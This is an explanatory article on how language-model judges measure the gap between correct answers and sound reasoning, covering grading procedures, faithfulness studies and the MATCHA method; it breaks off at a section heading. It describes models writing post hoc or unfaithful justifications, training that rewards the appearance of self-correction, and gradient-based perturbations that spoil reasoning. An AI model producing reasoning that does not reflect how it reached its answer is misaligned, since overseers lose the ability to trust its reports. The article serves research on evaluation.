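# Language-model judges and the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning consistency

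## What the gap is and why a judge is needed to measure it

Language models usually write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, along with their answer. The reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, so a program that compares answers with an answer key will give it full marks. Cancelling the 3s in 13/32 the same way gives 1/2, which is wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the cancelled 6s to illustrate numerical coincidence, one of six kinds of flawed reasoning that they found behind correct answers from a small model trained on mathematics.

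Most benchmarks report answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer is correct. Reasoning consistency is stricter, requiring the written steps to be correct, follow from one another and support the stated answer. The gap between the two matters to anyone who uses the reasoning as well as the answer, such as a student learning from a solution or a developer training a new model on solutions selected by their answers alone. A few lines of code can check an answer, but checking the reasoning requires reading it. At the scale of a benchmark, the reader is usually an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to grade the first model's output. Judges also make mistakes, so a published figure for the gap reflects errors by both the judge and the model under test.

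### Four outcomes and two denominators

An answer is right or wrong and the reasoning behind it is sound or flawed, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and a perfect grader sorts them like this:

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Answer wrong | 30 | 220 | 250 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

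Accuracy is 75% and the right-and-sound rate is 60%. The gap between them is 15 percentage points, and it consists entirely of the 150 correct answers with flawed reasoning, which make up 20% of the 750 correct answers. In general, if A is accuracy and F is the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, the right-and-sound rate is A × (1 − F) and the gap is A × F, here 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. Much of the literature calls such outputs false positives and F the false positive rate. This can be confusing, because in ordinary statistics the false positive rate would be the 150 divided by all 370 flawed outputs, or 41%.

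In the 30 outputs in the lower left, the reasoning is sound but the model misstates its result, for example by deriving 12 and writing 21. Subtracting the share of all outputs with sound reasoning (63%) from accuracy gives 12 points. This understates the share of outputs with right answers and flawed reasoning, because the 30 wrong answers with sound reasoning offset 30 of them. Subtracting only the share of outputs that are both right and sound gives the correct figure.

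In a physics study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They counted 130 solutions as right and sound, 24 as right but flawed, 83 as wrong and flawed, and none as wrong but sound. Accuracy was therefore 65%, the gap was 10 points, and 16% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. The lack of wrong but sound solutions is probably due in part to the study's rules, which count any false claim in a numbered step as an error, since a wrong final result is normally such a claim. Wrong but sound solutions can occur when the answer is a prediction rather than the last line of a derivation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) sorts outputs into the same four categories and reports that valid rationales do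 not always come with correct predictions.

Whether the gap is reported in percentage points or as a share of right answers matters little for a single model but a great deal when comparing models. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) graded solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. A 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 got 7.4% of its answers right, and 40.6% of those had flawed steps. Abel 7B-002, a model specialised in mathematics, got 30.0% right, and 22.8% of those had flawed steps. The gap is therefore 3.0 points for the weaker model and 6.8 points for the stronger one. Measured in points, the stronger model looks more than twice as bad, even though its right answers are more likely to rest on sound reasoning. The gap in points cannot exceed accuracy, so a model with very low accuracy always has a small gap.

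By the same arithmetic, the gap can shrink when a single model gets worse. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) compressed the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes, and tested the model on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. With a full cache, the model got 56.7% right, and 11.8% of those right answers had flawed reasoning, which made the gap 6.7 points. Under one compression method, accuracy fell to 6.7% and the flawed share rose to 50%, yet the gap shrank to 3.3 points. That 50% is one of only two right answers, so the example shows little beyond the arithmetic. Ai and colleagues report both figures because a low count of flawed right answers can reflect low accuracy.

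The share of right answers that have flawed reasoning can rise merely because a model solves harder questions, since flawed reasoning tends to be more common on those questions. To avoid this problem, Ai and colleagues keep only the questions on which the full and compressed models give the same correct answer and the full model's reasoning is sound. They then count how often the compressed model's reasoning is flawed.

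### What "consistent" can mean

"Consistency" can refer to any of three properties: whether each step is correct, whether the steps support the stated answer, and whether the reasoning stays stable when someone changes the input.

Even the correctness of steps depends on the grader's rules. Suppose a question asks for the absolute value of x, and the model computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, so its final answer is still right. Mang and colleagues count this as flawed reasoning, and such harmless errors make up 15 of the 131 cases in their classification. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), human graders could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. They did count skipping essential steps as an error, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not label a plausible claim false merely because its proof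 is missing. Two teams could therefore grade the same outputs without making a mistake and publish different gaps.

A chain of thought may also contain false steps that don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which earlier steps each later step relies on, and finds that 79.6% of errors have no connection to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of reasoning. Conversely, a model may give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which examines counting tasks, 434 of 697 incorrect outputs gave a number that a reader could not derive from the visible reasoning. Some of that reasoning described a procedure without carrying it out, and some contradicted the number that followed. A grader who looks only for false statements may miss such an output, and only that kind of grader would count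 the 30 misstated results in the worked example as sound.

Stability is a property of reasoning across several versions of a question. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. For (−8) − (−5), some pupils reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative", so they answer −3, which is correct. For (−5) − (−8), the same rule gives −3 again, but the correct answer is 3. Swapping the numbers changes the question. Tests of language models more often use a perturbation, a small change to the input, such as a rewording, that is meant to preserve the question's meaning. If the answer stays the same after the perturbation but the reasoning does not, reasoning consistency has fallen further than accuracy, and the extra shortfall is the robustness gap. The MATCHA experiments are designed to find such cases.

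### Consistency and faithfulness

Unlike these properties, faithfulness concerns how the model arrived at its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if the written reasoning produced the answer. A model may recall an answer from its training data and write a flawless derivation for it, which is consistent but unfaithful. Its reasoning may also be faithful but unsound, as when it adds wrongly in one step and carries the wrong sum through to a wrong answer.

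A judge that reads only text cannot tell whether a model worked through its written derivation or had the answer beforehand. If one model of each kind prints the same derivation word for word, the judge receives identical input and has no basis for different verdicts. An experiment could distinguish the two models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sets one up with chains of three expressions, each of which should follow from the one before. The experimenter replaces the middle expression with another. If the model's last expression now follows from the replacement, the model was using its written steps. If it still follows from the first expression, the model was skipping the middle one.

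In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) break faithfulness into three conditions on a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. C must be sufficient, meaning that knowing C leaves little uncertainty about A (the entropy H(A | C) is low). C must be complete, meaning that P adds almost no information about A once C is known (the mutual information I(P; A | C) is near zero). Completeness fails when a hint in the prompt changes the answer but never appears in C. C must also be necessary, meaning that altering it changes A. Jia and colleagues point out that a transcript cannot establish necessity, because doing so requires changing C and observing the effect.

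Mang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on "miracle steps", where the model jumps to a correct expression without deriving it. They made the model answer without showing any working. The correct answer was among its 64 top candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some answers, though Mang and colleagues call the link correlational. A judge could have flagged the jump from the text, but would have needed more than the text to find its cause.

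In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how little the text of a solution reveals about which steps mattered. They let a model finish its solution 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached its original answer. Two self-checks in one geometry solution read almost alike, but one left that frequency unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Judges that saw only the text identified the influential steps better than chance, but the best scored about a ninth of the highest score attainable given the noise in the measurements. Models fine-tuned for the task reached roughly half the attainable score on solutions with wrong answers and only 10 to 20% of it on solutions with right answers. The solutions in these tests came from a small model. A logically necessary step can also leave the frequency unchanged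 if the model would have reached the answer anyway, so this kind of influence is only part of faithfulness.

### From hand checks to judges

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early count of right answers with flawed reasoning, using Minerva, a mathematical model from Google. They scored an answer as correct if it matched the reference, whatever the reasoning before it. They then read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels, and estimated that 8% of right answers overall had incorrect or incomplete reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. These figures are rough, because with 20 problems to a level, a single solution moves a level's figure by at least five points. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts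 reached the right answer, the model solved 84.5% of the problems. Where only one of the 256 attempts was right, about 30% of those successful solutions were flawed.

Two years later Xia and colleagues automated the reading with ReasonEval, a language model fine-tuned on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. It estimates the probability that each step is valid and gives each solution the score of its weakest step. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter WizardMath V1.1 got 31.0% of answers right and the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath got 18.7%, but their flawed shares were nearly the same, at 16.7% and 16.5%. People also graded a sample of solutions from two models and found flawed shares of 29.2% and 28.3%, compared with ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. This agreement is weaker support for ReasonEval than it looks, because Xia and colleagues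 used those human grades to choose the score below which a solution counts as flawed.

Wang and colleagues went back to human graders because the models they tried as detectors of flawed reasoning, including GPT-4o, performed poorly. They wanted to know whether inference scaling, which means spending more computation on each question, would close the gap between the share of answers that are correct and the share that are both correct and soundly reasoned. In one version, the model writes up to 256 solutions and a separate scoring model selects the best. Both shares rose with the number of solutions, but the gap persisted. The test sets had only 90 or 100 problems each, and Wang and colleagues say limited resources kept them from hand grading on a larger scale.

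A model judge is needed because expert grading takes so long. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, grading the 1,000 outputs of the worked example would take 2,500 hours, and each perturbed version of the questions would add another 2,500. The physicists who worked with Yeadon and colleagues graded only 174 of the 237 solutions.

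Exact matching makes final answers easy to check, and software can recognise that 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number. Matching doesn't work for reasoning, because a problem usually has many valid solutions and the answer key contains only one. Lewkowycz and colleagues print a Minerva solution that correctly finds a line's equation by a different route from the reference, and a comparison of steps would have marked it wrong. A mechanical checker can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a chain of thought in ordinary prose has to be translated first, and the checker then verifies only the translation.

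The remaining option is an LLM judge, which receives the question and the reasoning, with or without the reference answer (grading without it is called answer-blind), and returns a verdict. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly flawed reasoning that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly sound reasoning that it passes. Some papers define the positive case the other way round. Pandit and colleagues, for example, compute their "true positive rate" on correct steps, so it corresponds to specificity here. A judge that passes everything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, and Pandit and colleagues found weaker models close to that extreme. On the 750 right answers in the table, such a judge would agree with a perfect grader 80% of the time, which is why many studies correct agreement for chance. Its Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus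 specificity minus 1, would be zero.

A much better judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, would correctly flag 120 of the 150 flawed answers among the same 750 and mistakenly flag 60 of the 600 sound ones. Those 180 flags would give a gap of 18 points, when the true gap is 15, even though the judge missed a fifth of the real flaws.

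## How a judge grades reasoning

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on its task. "Grade this reasoning" can mean at least seven different tasks, and a judge misses different flaws in each.

### One flawed solution, seven procedures

Suppose the question is how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, and a model writes:

1. Every prime except 2 is odd.
2. The odd numbers from 3 to 20 are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19, which makes nine.
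3. Only 9 among these is not prime, so eight of them are prime.
4. There are therefore 8 primes from 1 to 20.

The answer is right only because two errors cancel. In step 3 the model overlooks that 15 is 3 × 5, and in step 4 it leaves out the 2 it set aside in step 1. The table shows what each procedure should return if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Procedure | What the judge receives | Result for this solution | Flawed? |
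|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference solution | Question, solution, reference solution | The two disagree about 15 and 2 | Yes |
| Separate labels | Question, solution, often the right answer | Answer right, reasoning wrong | Yes |
| First wrong step | Question, numbered steps | Step 3 | Yes |
| Two questions | Question, solution, sometimes the right answer | A premise is false and the conclusion does not follow | Yes |
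| Extracted conclusion | Reasoning without the stated answer | 8 or 9, depending on where the reasoning is cut | Depends |
| Scheme of argument | Sentences of the reasoning | 0.90 out of 1 | No |
| Several judges, merged findings | Question, numbered steps, final response | Steps 3 and 4 | Yes |

### Reference solutions and step labels

A judge given a reference solution decides whether the model's reasoning agrees with it. The reference makes slips easy to spot. When the task is to count the primes up to 20, for example, a reference that lists all eight exposes a solution that omits 2 or includes 15. This method is least reliable on valid solutions that take another route, such as subtracting 1 and the 11 composite numbers from the 20 numbers. But if the instructions are loosened to accept any route to the right result, the judge is again checking only the answer. Seeing the right answer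 can also sway the judge, as a later section describes.

Labeling the answer and the reasoning separately sorts outputs directly into the four outcomes. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They split each solution into steps and had a judge label each step in light of the earlier ones. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, 194 (50%) had at least one wrong step, so their reasoning counted as flawed. Those 388 solutions contained 1,928 steps, of which 350 (18.2%) were wrong. The flawed share F used to calculate the gap is the percentage of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning, which is 50% here.

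A judge that labels each step separately can miss that the steps, though all true, don't prove the conclusion. Step 4 of the primes solution is true, so a judge that checks it in isolation will pass it. Xie and colleagues' judge found no wrong step in 18 of the 609 solutions with wrong answers. It probably missed an error in some of these, but a model can also give a wrong answer because it misstates its result or stops before finishing.

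A judge that identifies the first wrong step returns only that step's number, or a code for "no error". This avoids the question of how to grade later steps that build on the error. It also leaves later, independent errors unrecorded, such as the missing 2 in the primes solution. This doesn't affect a count of flawed solutions, since one error is enough to make a solution flawed, but anyone who wants to repair the reasoning or count kinds of error needs the later errors too. Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing step has no number for the judge to return.

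### Premises, inferences and conclusions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, split the verdict into two questions. They had altered the internal activations of small models to push them from right answers to wrong ones, and wanted to see what happened to the written reasoning. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, received the question, the correct answer, the model's wrong answer and its full response. It returned two yes-or-no verdicts with explanations: whether the reasoning contains a false statement, and whether the conclusion follows if every statement is assumed true. Together these give four labels:

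| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of non-entailment, a model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and the jeep older than a wagon, then marked as true the statement that the sports car was the newest. Other cases are harder to classify. One model wrote that Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel". The judge counted this as a false premise, but it could equally be called a bad inference from a true premise. Step 3 of the primes solution is ambiguous in the same way. The counts for each kind of flaw are therefore less certain than the total.

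When Cox and colleagues ran the judge again on 200 outputs, it repeated its verdict on the premises 92.0% of the time and its verdict on the conclusion 89.5% of the time. The combined label stayed the same for only 81.5% of outputs, since it changes if either verdict does. All these outputs had wrong answers, so the test doesn't show how well the two questions work on right answers with flawed reasoning. The judge is likely to miss some omitted steps, because if it can fill in a missing step, it may label the conclusion as following from the premises.

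In a narrower procedure, the judge only identifies the answer that the reasoning reaches. It receives the reasoning without the stated answer and returns a conclusion, or "none", which a program compares with the stated answer. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. The procedure suits outputs like those in the counting tasks described earlier, where the stated number often could not be derived from the visible reasoning. But it misses every error that carries through to the answer. For example, a model that cancels the 3s in 13/32 and answers 1/2 passes, because its reasoning leads to 1/2.

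The result also depends on where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. For a separate experiment, Cox and colleagues needed chains of thought that implied an answer without stating it, so they cut each one before the final-answer sentence and before any earlier remark that gave the answer away, such as "This is implausible because". Step 4 of the primes solution is such a remark. With step 4 included, the judge extracts 8 as the conclusion, which matches the stated answer. Without it, a careful judge counts 2 along with the eight supposed odd primes and gets 9, which reveals the flaw because it doesn't match the stated answer.

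### Rubrics and schemes of argument

A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular problem or kind of problem. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 write rubrics for 16,000 problems by comparing right and wrong solutions to each. The items describe good standard practice, known pitfalls, and optional extras such as a cross-check. The judge marks whether each item applies to the solution and which step it concerns. Good practice earns up to 0.8 points, pitfalls lose up to 1.0, and extras earn up to 1.0.

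Xie and colleagues use these scores to train models and keep them separate for each step. Adding them up over a whole solution could hide a flaw. A solution that follows all the good practice but falls into one of five pitfalls would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which looks respectable despite the error. A rubric can also miss errors that its writer did not foresee. For example, an item about wrongly counting 1 as prime would not catch the mistake about 15.

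Rubrics may also reward the appearance of care. On the 2025 AIME, the untrained model used an average of 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution. The average was 25.4 after training on whole-solution rubric scores and 14.8 after training on step-by-step scores. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to rewarding visible effort. But they did not include a model trained on answers alone, so training in general may explain part of it.

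A scheme of argument ignores the content of a problem and looks at the form of the reasoning. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, use a small trained classifier and fixed rules instead of a prompted LLM judge. The classifier gives each sentence any of eight labels that apply. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument:

- claim
- data
- warrant, which links data to a claim
- backing, which supports a warrant
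- qualifier, which expresses certainty or doubt
- rebuttal

The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people check their own thinking. The score is

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C, where C = ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1).

V measures how closely, on average, a sentence's labels match an approved combination. C depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences. Moving from data to a claim is good, for instance, but moving from monitoring to a qualifier is bad because it suggests hesitation.

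Suppose the classifier labels the four steps of the primes solution as backing, data, claim and claim. Each label is approved on its own, so V is 1. One of the three transitions is good and the others are neutral, so C is ½ × (1/3 + 1) = 0.67. The total is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90. A corrected solution with the same kinds of sentences would also score 0.90.

Kim and Yang acknowledge this limit. They describe an electrochemistry solution that scored 0.86 despite a false premise about reaction speeds and a wrong answer. A correct psychiatric diagnosis scored 0.42 because the model hedged between alternatives, although every factual statement they checked in it was valid. When they trained a model to maximise TRACE alone, its reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When they added a reward for length, the model wrote well-structured but irrelevant reasoning.

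Across 273 model-benchmark pairs, the average TRACE score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. Kim and Yang tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy, which weakens this evidence. Within broad subject areas, the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by only 0.04 to 0.07. TRACE may help describe a model's style of reasoning, but it can't identify right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

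### Merging the findings of several judges

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give the same grading task to several models, usually three to five, called jurors. Each juror works alone at first, with the problem, the numbered steps and the final response but no reference answer, so the grading is answer-blind. It returns a list of defects, each with step numbers, an explanation, a severity and quotations as evidence. Jurors also rate each criticism's specificity from 1 to 5 and discard any rated below 4. This removes vague complaints, but it may also remove real flaws that are hard to locate in a particular step.

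In one olympiad solution, a model claimed that every root of an equation, except 1, had an absolute value below 1. A juror tried the simplest case, which factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), and found the root −2. The rest of the model's argument relied on that claim. Under the jury's rules, any step that relies on an error also counts as wrong and is given the same severity, so the jury should flag step 4 of the primes solution as well as step 3.

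The jurors' lists of defects can be merged in two ways. In consolidation, one model repeats the grading, treating all the jurors' findings as unverified leads. In deliberation, the jurors debate while a moderator, who sees neither the problem nor the solution, chooses who speaks and decides when to stop. A defect stays on the list if a majority endorses it or nobody contests it. With a jury of five small and medium-sized open-weight models, deliberation found 77.4% of the wrong steps and consolidation found 71.3%. Consolidation raised fewer false alarms, and 82.9% of the steps it flagged were wrong, compared with 78.3% for deliberation.

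A simple majority vote did much worse, finding only 38% to 63% of wrong steps across six juries, because jurors rarely cite exactly the same step. Merging rules are unlikely to recover a flaw that every juror misses, and a moderator who cannot see the solution cannot notice it.

### What counts as an error

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for borderline defects, such as an error that the model later corrects. Suppose the model follows step 3 of the primes solution with "Wait, 15 is 3 × 5, so that leaves seven, and adding 2 gives 8." Its final argument is now sound, but step 3 is still false. A judge that names the first wrong step will flag step 3, while a judge that grades only the final argument will not. Wang, Singh and colleagues give their jurors a detailed rule for errors that carry forward but none for errors that the model corrects, so each juror has to decide whether to count those.

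Abandoned exploration poses a similar problem. The model might try a faulty shortcut, abandon it and then list the primes correctly. *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in chains of thought have no connection to the final answer. A study that counts every error will therefore report a larger gap than one that grades only the steps behind the answer.

By contrast, leaving out the hard parts of a solution can help it pass a judge that looks only for false statements, because it contains fewer statements that could be false. Such a judge would pass a solution that says only "There are 8 primes from 1 to 20", while a judge that requires a derivation would fail it. The missing work is trivial here, but in an olympiad proof it may be the whole difficulty of the problem.

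A false side claim raises the question of severity. The model might remark that 19 is the largest prime below 25, when 23 is larger, and never use the remark. The jurors' scale has four levels:

- **Neutral:** a different approach or style, which is not a flaw. Valid solutions that differ from the usual one belong here.
- **Minor:** an imprecision that does not affect the outcome.
- **Major:** a significant but local error, such as a slip in arithmetic.
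- **Fatal:** a false rule or fact that would carry over to other problems.

The cut-off on this scale can change the gap considerably. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran a jury on 1,920 solutions to the 2026 AIME by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Of the 1,536 solutions with right answers, the jury found at least a minor defect in 505, or 33%. Counting every defect would make the gap 26 points. But the right-answer solutions had an average of only 0.17 fatal defects each, so at most about 17% of them had one. Counting only fatal defects would make the gap 14 points or less. Nobody checked these severity labels against human grades, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the model, but the difference between them comes entirely from the cut-off.

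Rates per step also depend on how a study divides the text into steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues start a new step when a blank line follows the end of a sentence, which gave the AIME solutions an average of 154 steps. The solutions with right answers in Xie and colleagues' sample had about five. The two studies' error rates per step are therefore barely comparable.

### How wording, scale and effort change verdicts

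*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared 60 judge designs that combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge received 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. The table shows how often a verdict changed when only one design choice changed. The ambiguous answers are the 47 on which fewer than 90% of the designs agreed.

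| Choice varied | Verdicts changed, all answers | Verdicts changed, ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detail | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |

The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. Prompt detail had little effect on accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistake they made. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52.4% with the longest, which added detailed rules and more examples. At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the short prompt, about 17 of these would be false passes and 4 would be false failures, overstating Gemini's accuracy by roughly 2 points. With the long prompt, the errors would nearly cancel. Changing the reasoning effort from medium to low had no significant effect on accuracy, the balance of errors or how often verdicts changed.

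The 96.5% is probably too high. For 553 of the answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict of the same 60 designs as the truth, so an error that most judges shared would count as correct.

They tested rating scales on a different task, rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. They converted all ratings to a 1-to-7 scale and found that changing the original scale shifted the mean toxicity rating by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93. Most of this shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, perhaps because judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the average shift was 0.07.

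None of these tasks involved grading reasoning, which may be more like grading the ambiguous answers than the easy ones. In a small direct test, Wang, Singh and colleagues compared a simple prompt with their own much longer one on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of olympiad-level solutions. They scored GPT-5.4 by the harmonic mean of its sensitivity and specificity in judging individual steps. It got 85.3 with the simple prompt and 83.9 with the longer one, a difference within the margin of error.

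A judge's verdict on the same text can change with the answer format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components affected the verdicts of five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Some components in the middle and later layers contributed to both ratings and yes-or-no labels, while others, mostly near the output, contributed to only one. The researchers then recorded the activity of the shared components during a prompt that called for a top rating, and copied it into the same model during a prompt that would normally lead to "No" or another negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the verdict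 at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so 96.8% of the time on the sentence-similarity task but no more than 5.3% of the time on the others.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that these models form a stable judgement and that inconsistency arises when they convert it into a particular format. The evidence is strong for Qwen2.5-7B but weaker for the other models because, as they acknowledge, a failed transfer could also mean that the shared components behave differently in each format. They didn't test models on grading reasoning. If the effect occurs there too, a study in which a judge scores reasoning from 1 to 5 and anything below 3 counts as flawed could report a different gap from one in which the same judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.

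## MATCHA: altering the question while the answer stays right

MATCHA (Misaligned Answer and Thought CHAin) searches for small changes to a question that leave a model's answer right but spoil its reasoning. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* to test what they call the Decoupling Hypothesis, that correct answers often hide justifications that were made up afterward and did not produce them. They used LLM judges to measure the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning consistency. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

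In one MATCHA example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, and the task is to find the total. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, adds the numbers correctly and answers 16. MATCHA then inserts stray fragments of text into the question, including "amps-bal" between Sally and Jessica. The model still answers 16, but its reasoning now counts "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reaches 18. Its output includes a comment that this doesn't match the answer it gave.

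### Why the answer comes first

In the balloon example, the model states its answer before its reasoning, an order Jiang and colleagues impose throughout. In the usual order, the answer depends on the reasoning, so a change that spoils the reasoning often spoils the answer too, which makes it hard to study bad reasoning behind right answers. Putting the answer first prevents later errors in the reasoning from affecting it. The model still generates its own answer to the altered question, however, and may get it wrong.

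Jiang and colleagues also argue that this order resembles real use, in which models often justify answers they have already chosen. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso provide some evidence for this in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of instruction-tuned models just before the chain of thought began, and found that the models had often determined their answer by then.

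Even so, a model that reasons first can still change its answer, whereas MATCHA's set-up makes the reasoning post hoc by design. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately creates post hoc reasoning in a similar way, by putting the correct answer in the prompt and training a model to write plausible reasoning for it. If DeepSeek-R1-7B had reasoned first about the altered balloon question, it would probably have reached 18 and answered 18, an ordinary error that an answer check would catch. MATCHA can therefore measure how well a model justifies an answer it has already given, but it can't show that answers and reasoning disagree when the reasoning comes first, which is how people normally use a chain of thought.

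Putting the answer first also changes which questions enter the study. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, the five models tested got only 9.9% to 24.8% right. Such models normally do far better when they work through the steps first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this is because a model that must begin with its conclusion commits to an answer before writing the reasoning that would inform it. MATCHA alters only questions that the model first answered correctly, so its GSM8K results cover the minority of problems that a model could solve, or guess, without written working.

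### How the search alters a question

MATCHA needs a numerical measure of how much the reasoning and the answer have changed. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). MATCHA records these predictions for the original question, answer and reasoning, and compares them with the predictions after a change to the question. The objective is

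L_opt = L_c − λ × L_a.

L_c is the cross-entropy between the old and new predictions over the reasoning, which grows as the new predictions move away from the old ones. L_a is the same quantity for the text up to the end of the answer. The search aims for a large L_c and a small L_a. Jiang and colleagues include the weight λ to balance the two parts. It is the length of the reasoning divided by the length of the text before it, so 60 tokens of reasoning after 600 tokens of prompt and answer gives λ = 0.1.

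This formula does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. A valid explanation that reaches the answer in a different way also raises L_c, so a judge has to decide whether the reasoning has become wrong.

The token-level version of the search changes the text of the question:

1. It inserts random tokens at random places, about one for every five tokens in the question.
2. The model answers the new question. The search stops if the answer is wrong or the judge already finds the reasoning flawed.
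3. Otherwise, the search uses gradients, which estimate how each token affects the objective, to pick the most influential inserted tokens and a replacement for each. It leaves the original words alone.
4. A second judge checks each replacement and rejects it if the question's meaning has changed.
5. After five rounds of replacement, the model answers again and the first judge grades its reasoning.

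A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The embedding-level version of the search adjusts these numbers and leaves the text unchanged. Each adjustment goes in the direction that raises the objective, within a limit ε small enough that each embedding still corresponds to the same token. The search takes up to five steps, and after each one the model answers again and the judge grades the reasoning.

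Users can't type an embedding-level change into a chatbot, and Jiang and colleagues consider the token-level version more realistic. The meaning checks also make it slower. For Llama-3-8B on SingleEq, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, the token-level version took 17.5 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, compared with about two hours for the embedding-level version.

### The judge of meaning

The judge that checks the question's meaning is DeepSeek-R1-7B, which is also one of the models under test. It is prompted to check whether the numbers, names or important verbs have changed.

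It seems to have been lenient. In one published example, Mr. Guzman buys 48 doughnuts in 4 boxes, and the altered question says he bought "4 preferred8 doughnuts". Mistral-7B then reasoned about boxes of 4 doughnuts each. In another, three women at a party wear 4-inch heels and three wear 2-inch heels. The altered question has the first group "wearing twelve blond 4 inch heels", and Zephyr-7B-beta reasoned about 12 blondes. A person could probably guess the original question in both cases, but the text no longer has the same numbers. A model that takes the garbled version literally is misreading a damaged question, which is a different failure from being unable to explain its answer.

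This judge checks only replacement tokens, so some altered questions never reach it. If the random insertions in the first step already spoil the reasoning, the search records a success without checking whether the question still means the same thing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that token-level changes may slightly affect the question's meaning.

### The judge of reasoning

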